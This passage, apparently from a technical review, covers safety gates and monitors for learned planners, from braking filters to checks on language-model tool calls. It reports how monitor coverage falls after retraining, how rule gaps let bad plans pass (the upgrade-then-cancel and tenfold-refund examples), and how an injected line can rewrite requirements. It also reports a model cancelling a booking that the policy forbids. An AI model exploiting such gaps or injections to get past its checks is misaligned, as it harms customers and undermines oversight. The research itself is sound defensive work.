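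A first spike from unit 1 started the 1.2-second wait, and a second spike was present when the wait ended. Airbus reproduced the aircraft's recorded movement in a simulation using 50.6 degrees for the second spike and a correct reading of 2.3 degrees from unit 2. These two values average about 26 degrees, which would indicate a stall, so the computers commanded the nose down.

The aircraft had three primary flight computers, each with two channels that checked each other. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but from the same specification, which contained the flaw. Because the channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, they detected a difference, but only after the pitch-down had begun. Another computer took over and commanded a second, milder pitch-down less than three minutes after the first.

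Taking the median of the three units would have filtered out the spikes. The designers had avoided it because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage and could both be wrong when the aircraft flew slightly sideways. The method they chose to guard against this shared error left the system vulnerable to an error in a single unit.

The ATSB found that reviews, safety analysis, tests and simulations during development had all missed the flaw. The flaw was known to have caused a pitch-down only once in over 28 million flight hours. According to the ATSB, Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one unit would no longer affect it. Engineers could state that requirement formally and try to prove it. An attempt to prove it for the original algorithm should have failed and exposed the case of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. A proof for the braking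 gate should likewise cover the software that calculates the distance *d* from raw sensor data.

### Why learned perception needs statistical evidence

If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, engineers have no formula for deriving an error limit of 5 metres. They have to measure the errors, so the limits of statistical testing apply again, even if the gate's code and rule have complete proofs.

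Engineers often set the limit using conformal prediction. For example, they might record the network's largest error on each of 99 journeys and use the 95th smallest of these errors as the limit. If the next journey comes from the same source as the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it stays within the limit with probability at least 95%.

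*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) builds a safety filter on a limit for estimation error. With probability at least 1 − α, the error stays within this limit at every checked moment of a mission. The rest of the proof is deterministic, so the machine stays safe for the whole mission with at least the same probability.

The limit has to cover the mission as a whole. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes this from a separate guarantee for each moment, which weakens as the mission gets longer. The same problem arises with several measured quantities. Wan and colleagues calculate that 13 independent intervals, each correct 95% of the time, are all correct at once only 51% of the time.

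The calibration journeys also depend on the planner that drove them. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) studies a walking robot that uses a pre-trained network to draw boxes around obstacles such as chairs. Enlarging the boxes by a calibrated margin makes them more likely to enclose the obstacles. But the larger boxes change the robot's route, so it views the obstacles from positions that were not in the calibration data. The margin can therefore become invalid even if the planner stays the same, and a new planner could change the viewpoints much more.

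Dixit and colleagues' remedy is to calibrate on rooms instead of journeys. For each room, they find the smallest margin that encloses all the obstacles from every viewpoint. They then choose a single margin large enough for the required share of rooms. The planner's route no longer matters, because the margin already allows for the worst viewpoint. In 100 new simulated rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below every target they set. With a margin based on the average over viewpoints, the rate exceeded every target.

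Nobody can check every viewpoint, so calibration used a fixed sample of positions available to any planner. Strictly, the guarantee covers only planners that keep to those positions. It also requires stationary obstacles and new rooms that resemble the calibration rooms.

### GUARDIAN and attacks on perception

An attacker can cause errors that ordinary calibration data would not contain. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) considers an attacker who changes every pixel or sensor reading by up to a known amount to mislead the network that estimates the machine's state.

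In each cycle, a verification tool calculates limits on the network's output for every input the attacker could have altered. GUARDIAN then widens these limits by the network's ordinary estimation error to get a set that contains the true state. A precomputed table lists the states from which the machine can stay safe despite the worst disturbance. If the proposed command leads to such a state from every member of the set, GUARDIAN passes it on. Otherwise, it chooses the command whose worst-case outcome is safest.

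The proof covers any proposed command, so it does not depend on the planner. It also covers some cases in which part of the set of possible states is already unsafe, as in the braking example with a reading of 36 metres. However, the proof requires that, near the edge of the safe region, one direction of control helps in every possible state. Braking harder helps at any distance, but if an obstacle might be on either side, there may be no steering direction that helps in every state. The set must also be small enough, and the system has to check this as it runs.

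Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with a network that estimated its position from camera images. An attack that altered the images steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 sampled paths consistent with the altered images. For about three metres, the set of possible positions extended beyond the runway edge, and the filter commanded a full right turn. Each cycle took about 0.03 seconds, out of 0.1 seconds available.

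In another simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. GUARDIAN was more cautious where the arrangement of the landmarks made the estimate easier to corrupt. All the displayed paths stayed safe with GUARDIAN, but not with a standard filter that assumed the estimate was correct.

All the results come from simulation, and the taxiing images were only 8 by 16 pixels. The table of safe states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The guarantee also holds only if the assumed limit on the attack is correct. A small limit per pixel would not cover an attacker who painted a false line on the runway, because that changes some pixels a lot. The limit on the network's ordinary error comes from calibration after training, so this part of the guarantee depends on measurements.

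### Filters that account for what a robot can learn

Sometimes the uncertainty is about what a person will do next. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a simulated car approaching someone crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and may be heading for any of nine places. The car assigns a probability to each possibility and updates these probabilities, called its belief, as the person moves.

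A filter that guards against every possible movement is very cautious. Hu's belief-space filter excludes possibilities whose probability has fallen below a threshold, and it accounts for what the car will learn as the encounter continues. In 1,000 trials against a simulated person trained to cause failures, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that didn't use these probabilities, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%.

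The simulated person learned to keep the car's belief close to even by moving ambiguously, which lowers δ in the impossibility theorem.

The filter tracks 18 variables, but Hu notes that exact tables are impractical beyond about seven. Neural networks therefore replace the table and the fallback, and simulations replace the proof. Of 20,000 simulated runs, 438 were unsafe. Hu certifies from this count, with 99.999% confidence, that at least 97.34% of such encounters are safe.

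The car's predictions about the person failed in 475 runs, and 338 of these (71%) were unsafe, compared with about 0.5% of the other runs. Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognize starting situations in which the predictions would probably fail. In testing, it rejected 4.67% of starting situations. When it rejects one, the car hands control to a human driver or a more cautious filter. Of 20,000 new runs from the remaining situations, 107 were unsafe, and the certified figure rose to 99.21%. That figure excludes the rejected situations, which are likely to be the hardest and which the driver or backup filter still has to handle.

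The certificate covers ten-second encounters with one simulated opponent. Based on experience in simulation, Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent, but has not proved it. The certificate also applies only to the planner and filter that were tested together, because a different planner could lead the car into different encounters. Engineers would have to repeat the runs after replacing the planner, although simulating 20,000 encounters is much cheaper than driving them.

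## What changes when the planner is retrained and the gate is not?

Retraining a planner changes the inputs its gate receives, even if the gate stays the same. The planner chooses the acceleration that the braking gate checks, and its earlier choices largely determine the speed and distance too. The gate's operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs, therefore depends on the planner as well as the road.

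The version of the braking gate that calculates in whole millimetres works at 46 m/s but overflows at 50 m/s. With a planner that never exceeds 40 m/s, this fault never causes a failure, so no amount of driving will reveal it. But if the planner is retrained and reaches 50 m/s on an empty motorway, the unchanged gate will admit almost anything.

The corrections a gate makes can change a lot within a single training run. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a learned planner for a drifting car needed heavy corrections from its safety filter early in training and far fewer later.

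Retraining the planner can change the gate's coverage, which is the share of the planner's dangerous plans that the gate stops. Most gates handle some dangers better than others, so their coverage depends on which dangers the planner creates. It is therefore risky to reuse a coverage figure measured before retraining.

### How a better planner can cause more accidents

Suppose the braking gate stops every plan that would hit an obstacle ahead but cannot detect a plan that would swerve into a car alongside. The table gives invented figures for two planners driving the same distance.

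| | Old planner | Retrained planner |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that would hit an obstacle ahead | 90 | 15 |
| Plans that would hit a car alongside | 10 | 15 |
| All dangerous plans | 100 | 30 |
| Share the gate stops | 90% | 50% |
| Accidents | 10 | 15 |

The retrained planner makes less than a third as many dangerous plans, yet the vehicle has 50% more accidents. An engineer who assumed that the gate still stopped 90% of dangerous plans would have predicted three accidents instead of 15.

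Coverage can fall without an increase in accidents. If retraining had only removed 75 of the plans that would hit an obstacle ahead, coverage would have fallen from 90% to 60%, but there would still have been ten accidents. The vehicle became less safe because the new planner swerved into other cars more often. As long as the gate handles each kind of danger as well as before, accidents can increase only if some kind of danger becomes more common.

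### A simulated car that became less safe

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli looked for this effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network trained by trial and error drove the car, and a separate safety monitor ran conventional code. The monitor compared two successive scans from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, to estimate the relative speed of objects ahead. It triggered emergency braking if the car was getting too close to them.

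The team saved five versions of the network at different stages of training and ran each on the same 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination.

The team then replayed each trip exactly with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the replay would not have shown whether the monitor could handle it. Coverage was the fraction of recorded crashes that the monitor prevented.

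More training did not always reduce crashes. In the lightest traffic, the five versions had 0.95, 0.50, 0.66, 0.54 and 0.29 crashes per kilometre without the monitor. The table compares the two best versions, the second and the fifth.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
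| | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Second | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
| | Fifth | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | Second | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 |
| | Fifth | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

At every traffic level, the fifth version of the planner crashed less than the second without the monitor but more with it. The gap was widest with twice the vehicles, where the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it. Averaged over the four levels, the fifth version had 0.174 crashes per kilometre with the monitor. Estimating this rate from the coverage measured with the second version would have given 0.107, which is 39% too low.

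The monitor still prevented crashes with every version. With the monitor, the fifth version was safer than the first, so training helped overall. But a manufacturer that released the second version and later updated its cars to the fifth would have made them less safe, even though tests of the network alone would have shown a clear improvement.

Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error. Each version made only 600 trips at each traffic level, with at most one crash per trip, so the 4% rise in the lightest traffic could be chance. The fall in coverage there, from 76% to 57%, is much less likely to be chance. All five versions came from early in training, and even the best crashed about every three and a half kilometres without the monitor. A mature planner might behave differently. The team therefore presents the results as proof that the effect can occur, and makes no claim about how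 common it is in real cars.

The replay method also kept the monitor from causing accidents, because it could brake only when a crash was about to happen. Between the first and fifth versions, the false alarm rate doubled in the two settings with more vehicles, from 0.4% to 0.8% of the moments when the car needed no help. The simulation ran at ten steps a second, so 0.8% averages one false alarm about every 12 seconds, though the alarms may have come in bursts. On a real road, each burst could cause needless hard braking in front of other cars.

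### Planners that come to rely on the gate

Many developers also use the gate during training to keep trial and error from destroying the machine. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a planner trained this way may rely on the gate.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 networks to measure this, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, gate and training set-up. The simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. After training, each network attempted its task 100 times, both with and without a gate.

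The table shows how often the spacecraft docked in two dimensions, with one learning algorithm and a Simplex-style gate that switched to a backup controller.

| Training set-up | Docked with gate | Docked without gate |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 73% | 27% |
| No gate, penalty for breaking a safety limit | 91% | 93% |
| Gate, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Gate, penalty whenever it intervened | 73% | 46% |
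| Gate, learning from its corrected commands | 2% | 0% |

A gate can improve a poor planner whether or not the planner has learned to rely on it. Hamilton and colleagues call a network dependent if its performance drops significantly without the gate, and they say that only training with a gate can cause this. Their own results cast doubt on that claim, because networks that had never trained with a gate or a penalty also did much worse without a gate, falling from 73% to 27%.

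The results show that a high success rate with the gate is a poor guide to how well the planner performs alone. Two set-ups produced networks that docked more than 90% of the time with the gate. Without it, one group still docked 93% of the time and the other only 34%.

Penalizing interventions made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. In three-dimensional docking with the same kind of gate and algorithm, the penalized networks docked 89% of the time with the gate and 92% without it. Networks trained the same way but with different random seeds also gave different results, so engineers have to test the network they plan to release.

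On the pendulum task, one algorithm trained some networks using the gate's corrected commands. These networks kept the pole up for all 200 steps with the gate on, and the gate intervened about 28 times per run. They failed after about 65 steps on average without it. Networks that the same algorithm trained without a gate, or with a gate but without using its corrected commands, lasted all 200 steps whether the gate was on or off.

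Counting completed tasks can also hide a planner's dependence on its gate. In two dimensions, one group of penalized networks docked 93% of the time with a gate that changed commands as little as possible, and 80% of the time without it. But without the gate, they broke a safety limit on about 153 of the 391 steps in an average run.

### How a gate hides danger during training

A planner trained behind a safety filter can come to depend heavily on it. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained planners for robots in a shared space behind a filter that prevented collisions. When they used a standard learning algorithm and then removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

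One cause is that the gate can keep evidence of danger out of the training data. Suppose the vehicle is so close to an obstacle that the braking gate rejects any acceleration and brakes fully. Whether the planner proposes 2 m/s² or 4 m/s², the vehicle brakes and nothing bad happens. The algorithm may therefore rate both proposals too highly.

The filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the data contain few examples of them. Without the filter, the robots soon reach situations they weren't trained for.

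Gadipudi and colleagues address both problems. They train their planner only on commands that the robots carried out, and they also train it to imitate the filter's responses in artificial near-collisions. With the filter removed, planners that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. By the 3/n formula, that supports a collision rate below about one in 600 episodes for the same mix of scenes. Planners that received data on the whole scene did worse, colliding in up to 8.3% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

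The team also proves a bound on how far a robot can enter its safety margin, assuming the robot can change speed instantly. The filter limits the robot's speed towards an obstacle to α times its remaining distance from the margin. If the planner never exceeds this limit by more than ν, the robot enters the margin by at most ν/α. For example, if ν is 0.05 m/s and α is 1 per second, it enters by at most 5 centimetres, however long it runs. The training error can be converted into a probability of collision only if the artificial situations represent the operational profile, meaning the situations the robots meet in use.

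Developers can also leave the filter in place. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that the planner's dependence on the filter is then not a problem for performance. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots use the same filter in training and operation, and their planners learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. The paper calls using the same filter in both phases critical, which is a reason to freeze the gate when retraining the planner.

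A planner that depends on the gate still leaves the system less protected when the gate itself fails. Suppose the gate stops working for a whole journey once in 10,000 journeys, for reasons unrelated to the planner. If the planner would crash on one journey in 1,000 without the gate, these failures lead to a crash about once in 10 million journeys. If it would crash on almost every journey without the gate, they lead to a crash about once in 10,000.

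### What a sound gate still guarantees

Proofs show that a gate can protect a machine from any planner under certain conditions, though these experiments may seem to conflict with them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves such a result for planners that are still learning. It assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe command with a safe one and leaves every safe command unchanged. If the machine starts in its safe set and the filter never changes, the machine stays in that set with every planner that training produces.

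The proof works like the one for the braking gate and needs only the first half of the definition. The second half matters for performance. Oh and colleagues show that the best planner behind a perfect filter performs as well as the best safe planner if the same filter stays in place.

The monitor in Terrosi's simulation missed between a quarter and almost half of the crashes. A sound gate, by contrast, stops every plan that breaks its rule, whichever planner proposes it, as long as the gate's assumptions hold. Retraining the planner can therefore only move harm to dangers that the rule omits or to situations where an assumption is wrong.

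In the invented example, the braking gate stopped every plan that would have hit an obstacle ahead, and all the accidents came from swerving, which its rule does not cover. The gate was working correctly, but its coverage fell from 90% to 50% because the planner's mistakes changed. A retrained planner might also drive faster in the rain, so that the vehicle more often needs a braking rate it cannot achieve.

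The guarantee also depends on the filter being exact. *FAITH* (2026) trains planners through a learned filter that only approximates the ideal one, and acknowledges that its safety result therefore does not guarantee the safety of the controller in use.

Penalizing the planner for interventions discourages only the dangers that the gate detects, so it can make harm more likely in situations the gate's rule doesn't cover. Rewarding the planner for getting plans past the gate can have a similar effect. Terrosi and colleagues suggest testing whether using the monitor's alerts in training would further reduce the monitor's coverage. Developers who train in simulation can also penalize every collision, including those outside the gate's rule.

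### What to retest after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to reassess the planner and monitor together whenever the learned part changes. They acknowledge that this is much more work than testing the two separately. A proof about the gate still stands if nothing it depends on has changed, but engineers need to check what the new planner can change:

| What may have changed | How to check it |
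|---|---|
| Inputs to the gate | Compare the speeds, distances and proposals with those from the old planner, and test any new ranges |
| Dangerous plans and the gate's coverage | Replay the new planner's trips with and without the gate, and sort the crashes by kind |
| Use of the fallback | Run whole trips with the gate always active and other cars behind |
| Errors in the measured speed and distance | Repeat the calibration on the new planner's trips, unless it already covers every planner |
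| Response time | Measure the gate's slowest responses while it shares a computer with the new planner |
| Dependence on the gate | Run the new planner without the gate in simulation, and count violations as well as crashes |

Coverage becomes harder to measure as planners improve. Claiming at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence requires a test in which the gate stops about 29 independent dangerous plans in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If the planner produces one dangerous plan every 10,000 kilometres, the test takes about 290,000 kilometres of simulated driving. If retraining reduces the rate to one every 100,000 kilometres, the test takes about 2.9 million kilometres.

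Engineers can save time by testing the gate on dangerous plans they write themselves. These plans can expose faults, but their mix reflects what the engineers thought of, so the result does not measure coverage for the new planner.

Engineers can also save time by recording coverage separately for each kind of danger. After an update, they only need to measure how often the new planner creates each kind. In the invented example, the gate stops all plans that would hit an obstacle ahead and none that would hit a car alongside. Applying these rates to the retrained planner's 15 plans of each kind correctly predicts 15 accidents.

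Engineers can reuse the gate's figures for each kind of danger only if the gate handles that danger equally well with the old and retrained planners. A gate with a short-range sensor might stop most late-braking plans at 15 m/s but few at 30 m/s, so engineers would need separate figures for different speeds if the retrained planner drives faster. Retraining may also create a kind of danger that has no figure, and engineers will find it only by running the complete vehicle.

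## What do gates on language-model planners guarantee?

A language model that handles airline bookings plans in tool calls, which are requests to run a named function such as "cancel reservation RES123". A household robot controlled by a language model plans in similar steps, such as "open the fridge". A gate can check each step before it runs, but it has less to base that check on than the braking gate does.

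The braking gate calculates with speeds and distances, while a gate on tool calls works with a symbolic state, a list of facts such as "the fridge is open" or "the customer has agreed". Its rule usually starts as prose, such as an airline's cancellation policy, which someone has to translate before code can enforce it. A gate on tool calls may also have no safe equivalent of braking to a stop.

### Checking a two-step plan

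Suppose an airline lets its assistant cancel a reservation only if the customer has not flown any part of it. One tool checks whether the customer has flown any of the flights, and another cancels the reservation. A precondition is a fact that must hold before a step runs. Here, the precondition for cancelling is that an earlier check of the same reservation found no flown flights.

The gate starts with an empty record and works through the plan, adding the facts each step establishes. The table shows the case where every check finds no flown flights.

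| Plan | Record when the plan reaches "cancel" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check RES123, cancel RES123 | RES123 has no flown flights | Admit |
| Cancel RES123, check RES123 | Empty | Reject |
| Check RES456, cancel RES123 | RES456 has no flown flights | Reject |

Nobody knows the result of the check until it runs. If the gate examines the plan in advance, the plan therefore needs a branch that cancels if the check finds no flown flights and refuses otherwise. Alternatively, the gate can examine each call when the model proposes it. The gate can then use the earlier results, but it cannot determine whether the model will be able to finish the task.

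### When stopping halfway does harm

A customer might ask to move to another flight. The assistant cancels the old reservation and then tries to book the new one, but the gate rejects the payment because the card is not in the customer's profile. Every call that ran obeyed the rules, yet the customer now has no flight.

The braking gate avoids this kind of trap by always leaving the vehicle room to stop. A gate on tool calls would have to confirm that the whole task can be finished before it allows the first irreversible step. Robots face the same difficulty. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts a task that can no longer be recovered as a safety failure, and notes that an early mistake may stay hidden until a much later step.

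Blocking unsafe actions does not make the model find good ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the models still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study of customer-service tasks, and the reviewers rate most of the field's main findings as very uncertain.

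### Proving a plan before it runs

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, check both the whole plan and each call. The language model writes its plan as a small program with branches. Their system, Soteria, turns the program into proof obligations, which are statements that must be true if the plan is correct. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove that:

- every call meets its tool's preconditions;
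- the plan cannot get stuck before it reaches an end;
- every path through the plan obeys the policy.

Dafny checks the policy against a log of the calls on each path. The cancellation rule becomes "for every cancellation in the log, there is an earlier check of the same reservation that found no flown flights". In the paper's example, a plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The log for the path that cancels contains no check for flown flights, so the proof fails. Soteria sends the error back to the model, which had up to eight retries in the main experiments.

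A model may not follow a plan even if the plan has been verified. In Soteria's usual mode, the model may call tools outside the plan, and if no version of the plan passes in full, it continues with a partly verified one. A run-time monitor therefore checks each proposed call together with the calls already made, and blocks it if the combined sequence would break a rule. A strict mode permits only the next steps of a fully verified plan.

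The monitor prevented most of the violations. On 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan and 12 with verified plans built from reusable parts. Gemini 3 Flash committed 27 and 22. Adding the monitor reduced violations to zero for both models.

He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail and file handling. They counted a task as a success only if the model completed it without a violation. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria succeeded on 88% of airline tasks and 90% of retail tasks, against 56% and 47% for the best of four baselines. On file-handling tasks, Soteria succeeded on 19% and the best baseline on 12%. The advantage may be smaller for weaker models with fewer retries. In five airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and three retries, Soteria averaged 51% and a rule-based monitor called AgentSpec averaged 48%, with overlapping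 confidence intervals.

Soteria had no violations in any of these tests, whereas models without a guardrail had between 11 and 42 on each benchmark. However, He and colleagues counted violations of the same formal rules that the monitor enforces. This is good evidence that the monitor works, but the tests cannot detect a rule that misstates the airline's policy.

The Soteria evaluation does not measure how often the monitor blocks a harmless call. On the file-handling tasks, Opus completed 30% without a guardrail, counting completions that broke a rule, and 19% with Soteria. The monitor may have prevented some legitimate completions, but part of the difference may be tasks that the model could finish only by breaking a rule.

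### Hand-written rules for a household robot

A gate can also do without proofs. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) checks a robot's plans with about 250 lines of Python. The program tracks where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, and which objects are open or switched on. For instance, the robot can pick up an object only if it has found the object and has an empty hand, and it can put an object in a container only if the container is open. If a step fails, the language model rewrites only the remaining steps of the current sub-goal.

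Checking a plan takes about 0.008 milliseconds, so the gate adds almost nothing to the language model's running time. Bui and colleagues tested the gate in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, which checked whether each step was possible. Across five models and 38 tasks, the simulator accepted 71% of the steps in SAGE's plans and 60% of those from a planner that wrote its plan in a single attempt. The comparison favoured SAGE because its memory contained examples from these tasks.

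A separate comparison added the gate to several planners. The gate blocked 206 steps that broke a precondition and raised the single-attempt planner's share of accepted steps by about 11 percentage points. Planners that already used more structure gained less, and their gains were not statistically significant. SAGE's four main metrics do not show how many possible steps the gate wrongly blocked.

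Bui and colleagues call the blocked steps unsafe, but the rules describe what the robot can do, not what would cause harm. A robot could put a metal can in an open microwave, close the door and switch it on without breaking any of the rules above.

### Failing open and failing closed

A gate can crash or run out of time before it reaches a verdict. It fails open if the plan then goes ahead, and fails closed if the plan is blocked.

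*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a fail-open gating system for an in-car voice assistant. A language model drafts each reply and its tool calls, and 25 deterministic gates check the draft. One gate rejects identifiers that no earlier tool result contained, and another blocks certain actions until the driver says yes. If a gate finds a problem, the model revises the draft.

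If one of these gates raises an internal error, it contributes nothing to the verdict. Bouchekir and colleagues designed the gates this way so that a faulty check could not block a good draft. But if the consent gate crashes, the assistant may open a window without asking. The published algorithm also releases the last draft when the model runs out of revisions, even if that draft has not passed a final check. SAGE's repair algorithm likewise returns the model's final rewrite without checking it again, although a check before each step can still catch an error.

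When a gate fails open, letting drafts through if it crashes, the danger depends on which drafts crash it. Suppose 5% of drafts break a rule and the gate crashes on one draft in 1,000. If crashes are unrelated to violations, about one draft in 20,000 breaks a rule and gets through because of a crash. If only malformed drafts cause crashes and they all break a rule, the figure is one in 1,000. A new planner might produce many more malformed drafts, so the protection a fail-open gate offers depends on the planner.

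Failing closed also has a drawback, because the system stops without completing the request. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, studied business requests that pass through several language models. The first model lists the mandatory requirements, code signs the list, and the other models work from it. The researchers had an intermediary alter the list on the way. Without a signature, 79% of 48 runs with Qwen3-8B ended in a decision that broke a requirement. With a signature, the system detected the change and stopped, so it made no bad decisions but also completed no requests.

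If a gate's check crashes, the gate can either block the action or allow it. Engineers should choose based on how much harm a refusal would do. A car's assistant can safely refuse to open a window if its consent check crashes. But if the driver asks it to clear a fogged windscreen, refusing could be more dangerous than skipping the faulty check.

The in-car harness took part in a benchmark competition with 30 hidden tasks and three tries at each. It succeeded on all three tries for 53% of tasks, against 50% for the organizers' baseline, a difference of one task. It succeeded at least once on 80%, against 67%. It also used more than four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the baseline and took 19 seconds per turn instead of three. These scores cover whole tasks, so they don't show how many violations the gates missed or how many good drafts they sent back.

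| | He and colleagues (Soteria) | Bui and colleagues (SAGE) | Bouchekir and colleagues (in-car harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Fully verified plans obey the formal rules | Nothing | Nothing |
| Only tested | The run-time monitor and task success | Whether the simulator accepts the steps | Task success |
| Trusted | Rules, tool descriptions, Dafny and the monitor's code | Rules and the assumed effect of each step | A language model's translation of the policy, and the gates' code |
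| Main result against baseline | 88% of airline tasks against 56% (Opus 4.6) | 71% of steps against 60% | 53% of tasks against 50% |
| Violations | None of the formal rules | 206 steps blocked | Not counted separately |

### Should code or a language model do the checking?

A language model can also act as the checker, which avoids writing formal rules. Chen and colleagues compared a language-model checker with a deterministic verifier on the same decisions. Each of their synthetic tasks had three settings to choose and two mandatory requirements. In some runs, they inserted text that falsely claimed a requirement had changed or was optional. Qwen3-8B then made 61 first decisions that broke an original requirement. The deterministic verifier caught 79% of them, and the language-model checker, given the same information, caught 59%.

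The verifier also raised fewer false alarms than the language model. Of 28 correct decisions in runs with no attack or only a summarizing step, it wrongly flagged 12 fewer. Two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, made only 4 and 11 bad decisions in the corresponding test, too few for a firm comparison.

The verifier evaluated its formulas correctly but missed 13 of the 61 bad decisions because the first model had written some of the formulas incorrectly. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct requirements instead, none of Qwen3-8B's runs ended in a bad decision, although the system still declined many requests.

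A verifier that checks wrong formulas can make a good planner worse. With no attack and no verifier, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 1 of 36 runs and completed the other 35 correctly. With the verifier, it broke a requirement in 4 runs and completed 23 correctly. In eight runs the model had produced no usable list of requirements, and in others the verifier enforced wrong requirements.

### Who turns the policy into rules?

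For Soteria, a language model drafts the formal rules and people check them against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three domains and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. When they later audited their results, He and colleagues still had to correct some rules and add missing ones.

SAGE's developers wrote their rules from the list of actions the robot can perform. When they also tried deriving the rules automatically from records of which actions had succeeded, they recovered 14 of the 16 rules in the original simulated rooms and 13 in unfamiliar houses.

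In the car, a language model translates the policy when a conversation starts, and the system stores the translation for later conversations with the same policy. One clause requires that switching on the air conditioning also close any window more than 20% open. The translation specifies the tool that reads the window positions, the threshold of 20, and the command that closes a window. Code checks that the tools and their inputs exist. If the model wrote 80 instead of 20, the translation would still pass this check, and a half-open window would stay open.

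Chen and colleagues' system translates each new request into requirements with formulas. Code checks that every requirement quotes the request word for word and that its formula is well formed. Even so, when there was no attack, Qwen3-8B captured only 85% of the true requirements exactly, and 30% of the items it listed did not match a true requirement. Most of the wrong items were preferences that it had treated as mandatory.

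Error rates can be much higher when the model has to describe a whole planning problem. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of translations into PDDL, a standard language for such problems, had the right meaning. A syntax check does not catch these errors, because a translation can be grammatically valid and still differ in meaning from the original.

Translating at run time also gives an attacker a way to change the rule. Chen and colleagues added one line to the request that withdrew or rewrote a requirement, or told the model to leave it out. The quotation check did not help, because the false line was now part of the request. Code then signed the corrupted list, and the share of runs that ended in a bad decision rose:

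| Model | No attack | One added line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11% | 64% |
| gemma-4-12b | 17% | 97% |

Stricter checks before signing would have blocked every bad decision these attacks caused, but they refused 46%, 11% and 22% of ordinary requests. The share of requests completed correctly fell by only 8, 3 and 0 percentage points, because most of the refused requests would have failed anyway. The researchers based the checks partly on the wording of their own attacks, so other attacks might get through.

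If a language model generates a gate's rules at run time, the gate is frozen only if that model's output is frozen too. Rules that people have checked and stored, like Soteria's, can stay the same when developers replace the planner.

### How a bad plan can still pass

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes a question-answering system whose gate tests whether the answer appears in a retrieved document. A wrong answer that appears there would also pass.

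Soteria's airline rules have similar gaps. In one test without a guardrail, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a customer to business class, which made the reservation eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He et al. say the policy does not permit this. Soteria would have blocked that run because the model never checked for flown flights. But the published cancellation rules require only that check and a look-up showing that the reservation is eligible. If the model had upgraded the customer, looked up the reservation again and run the check, its cancellation would have satisfied both rules.

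Another of the paper's example rules requires a refund amount to be derived from data about the reservation. A refund of ten times the fare would satisfy that rule, because the amount is still derived from that data. Engineers would need a separate rule for the calculation.

A plan can also pass because the gate's facts are out of date. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the rule accepts any earlier calculation of the booking's age. Suppose the calculation gives 23.9 hours, and the customer takes 20 minutes to confirm. The booking is more than 24 hours old when the assistant cancels it, but the monitor finds a valid result in its log. An old look-up that showed business class also still counts after the customer has moved to economy.

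The in-car harness updates its record of the car's state with the effects of the assistant's own actions, but it does not detect when a passenger opens a window by hand. Its gate for missing information checks only whether the assistant has ever read the window positions. The assistant could therefore switch on the air conditioning with a window wide open.

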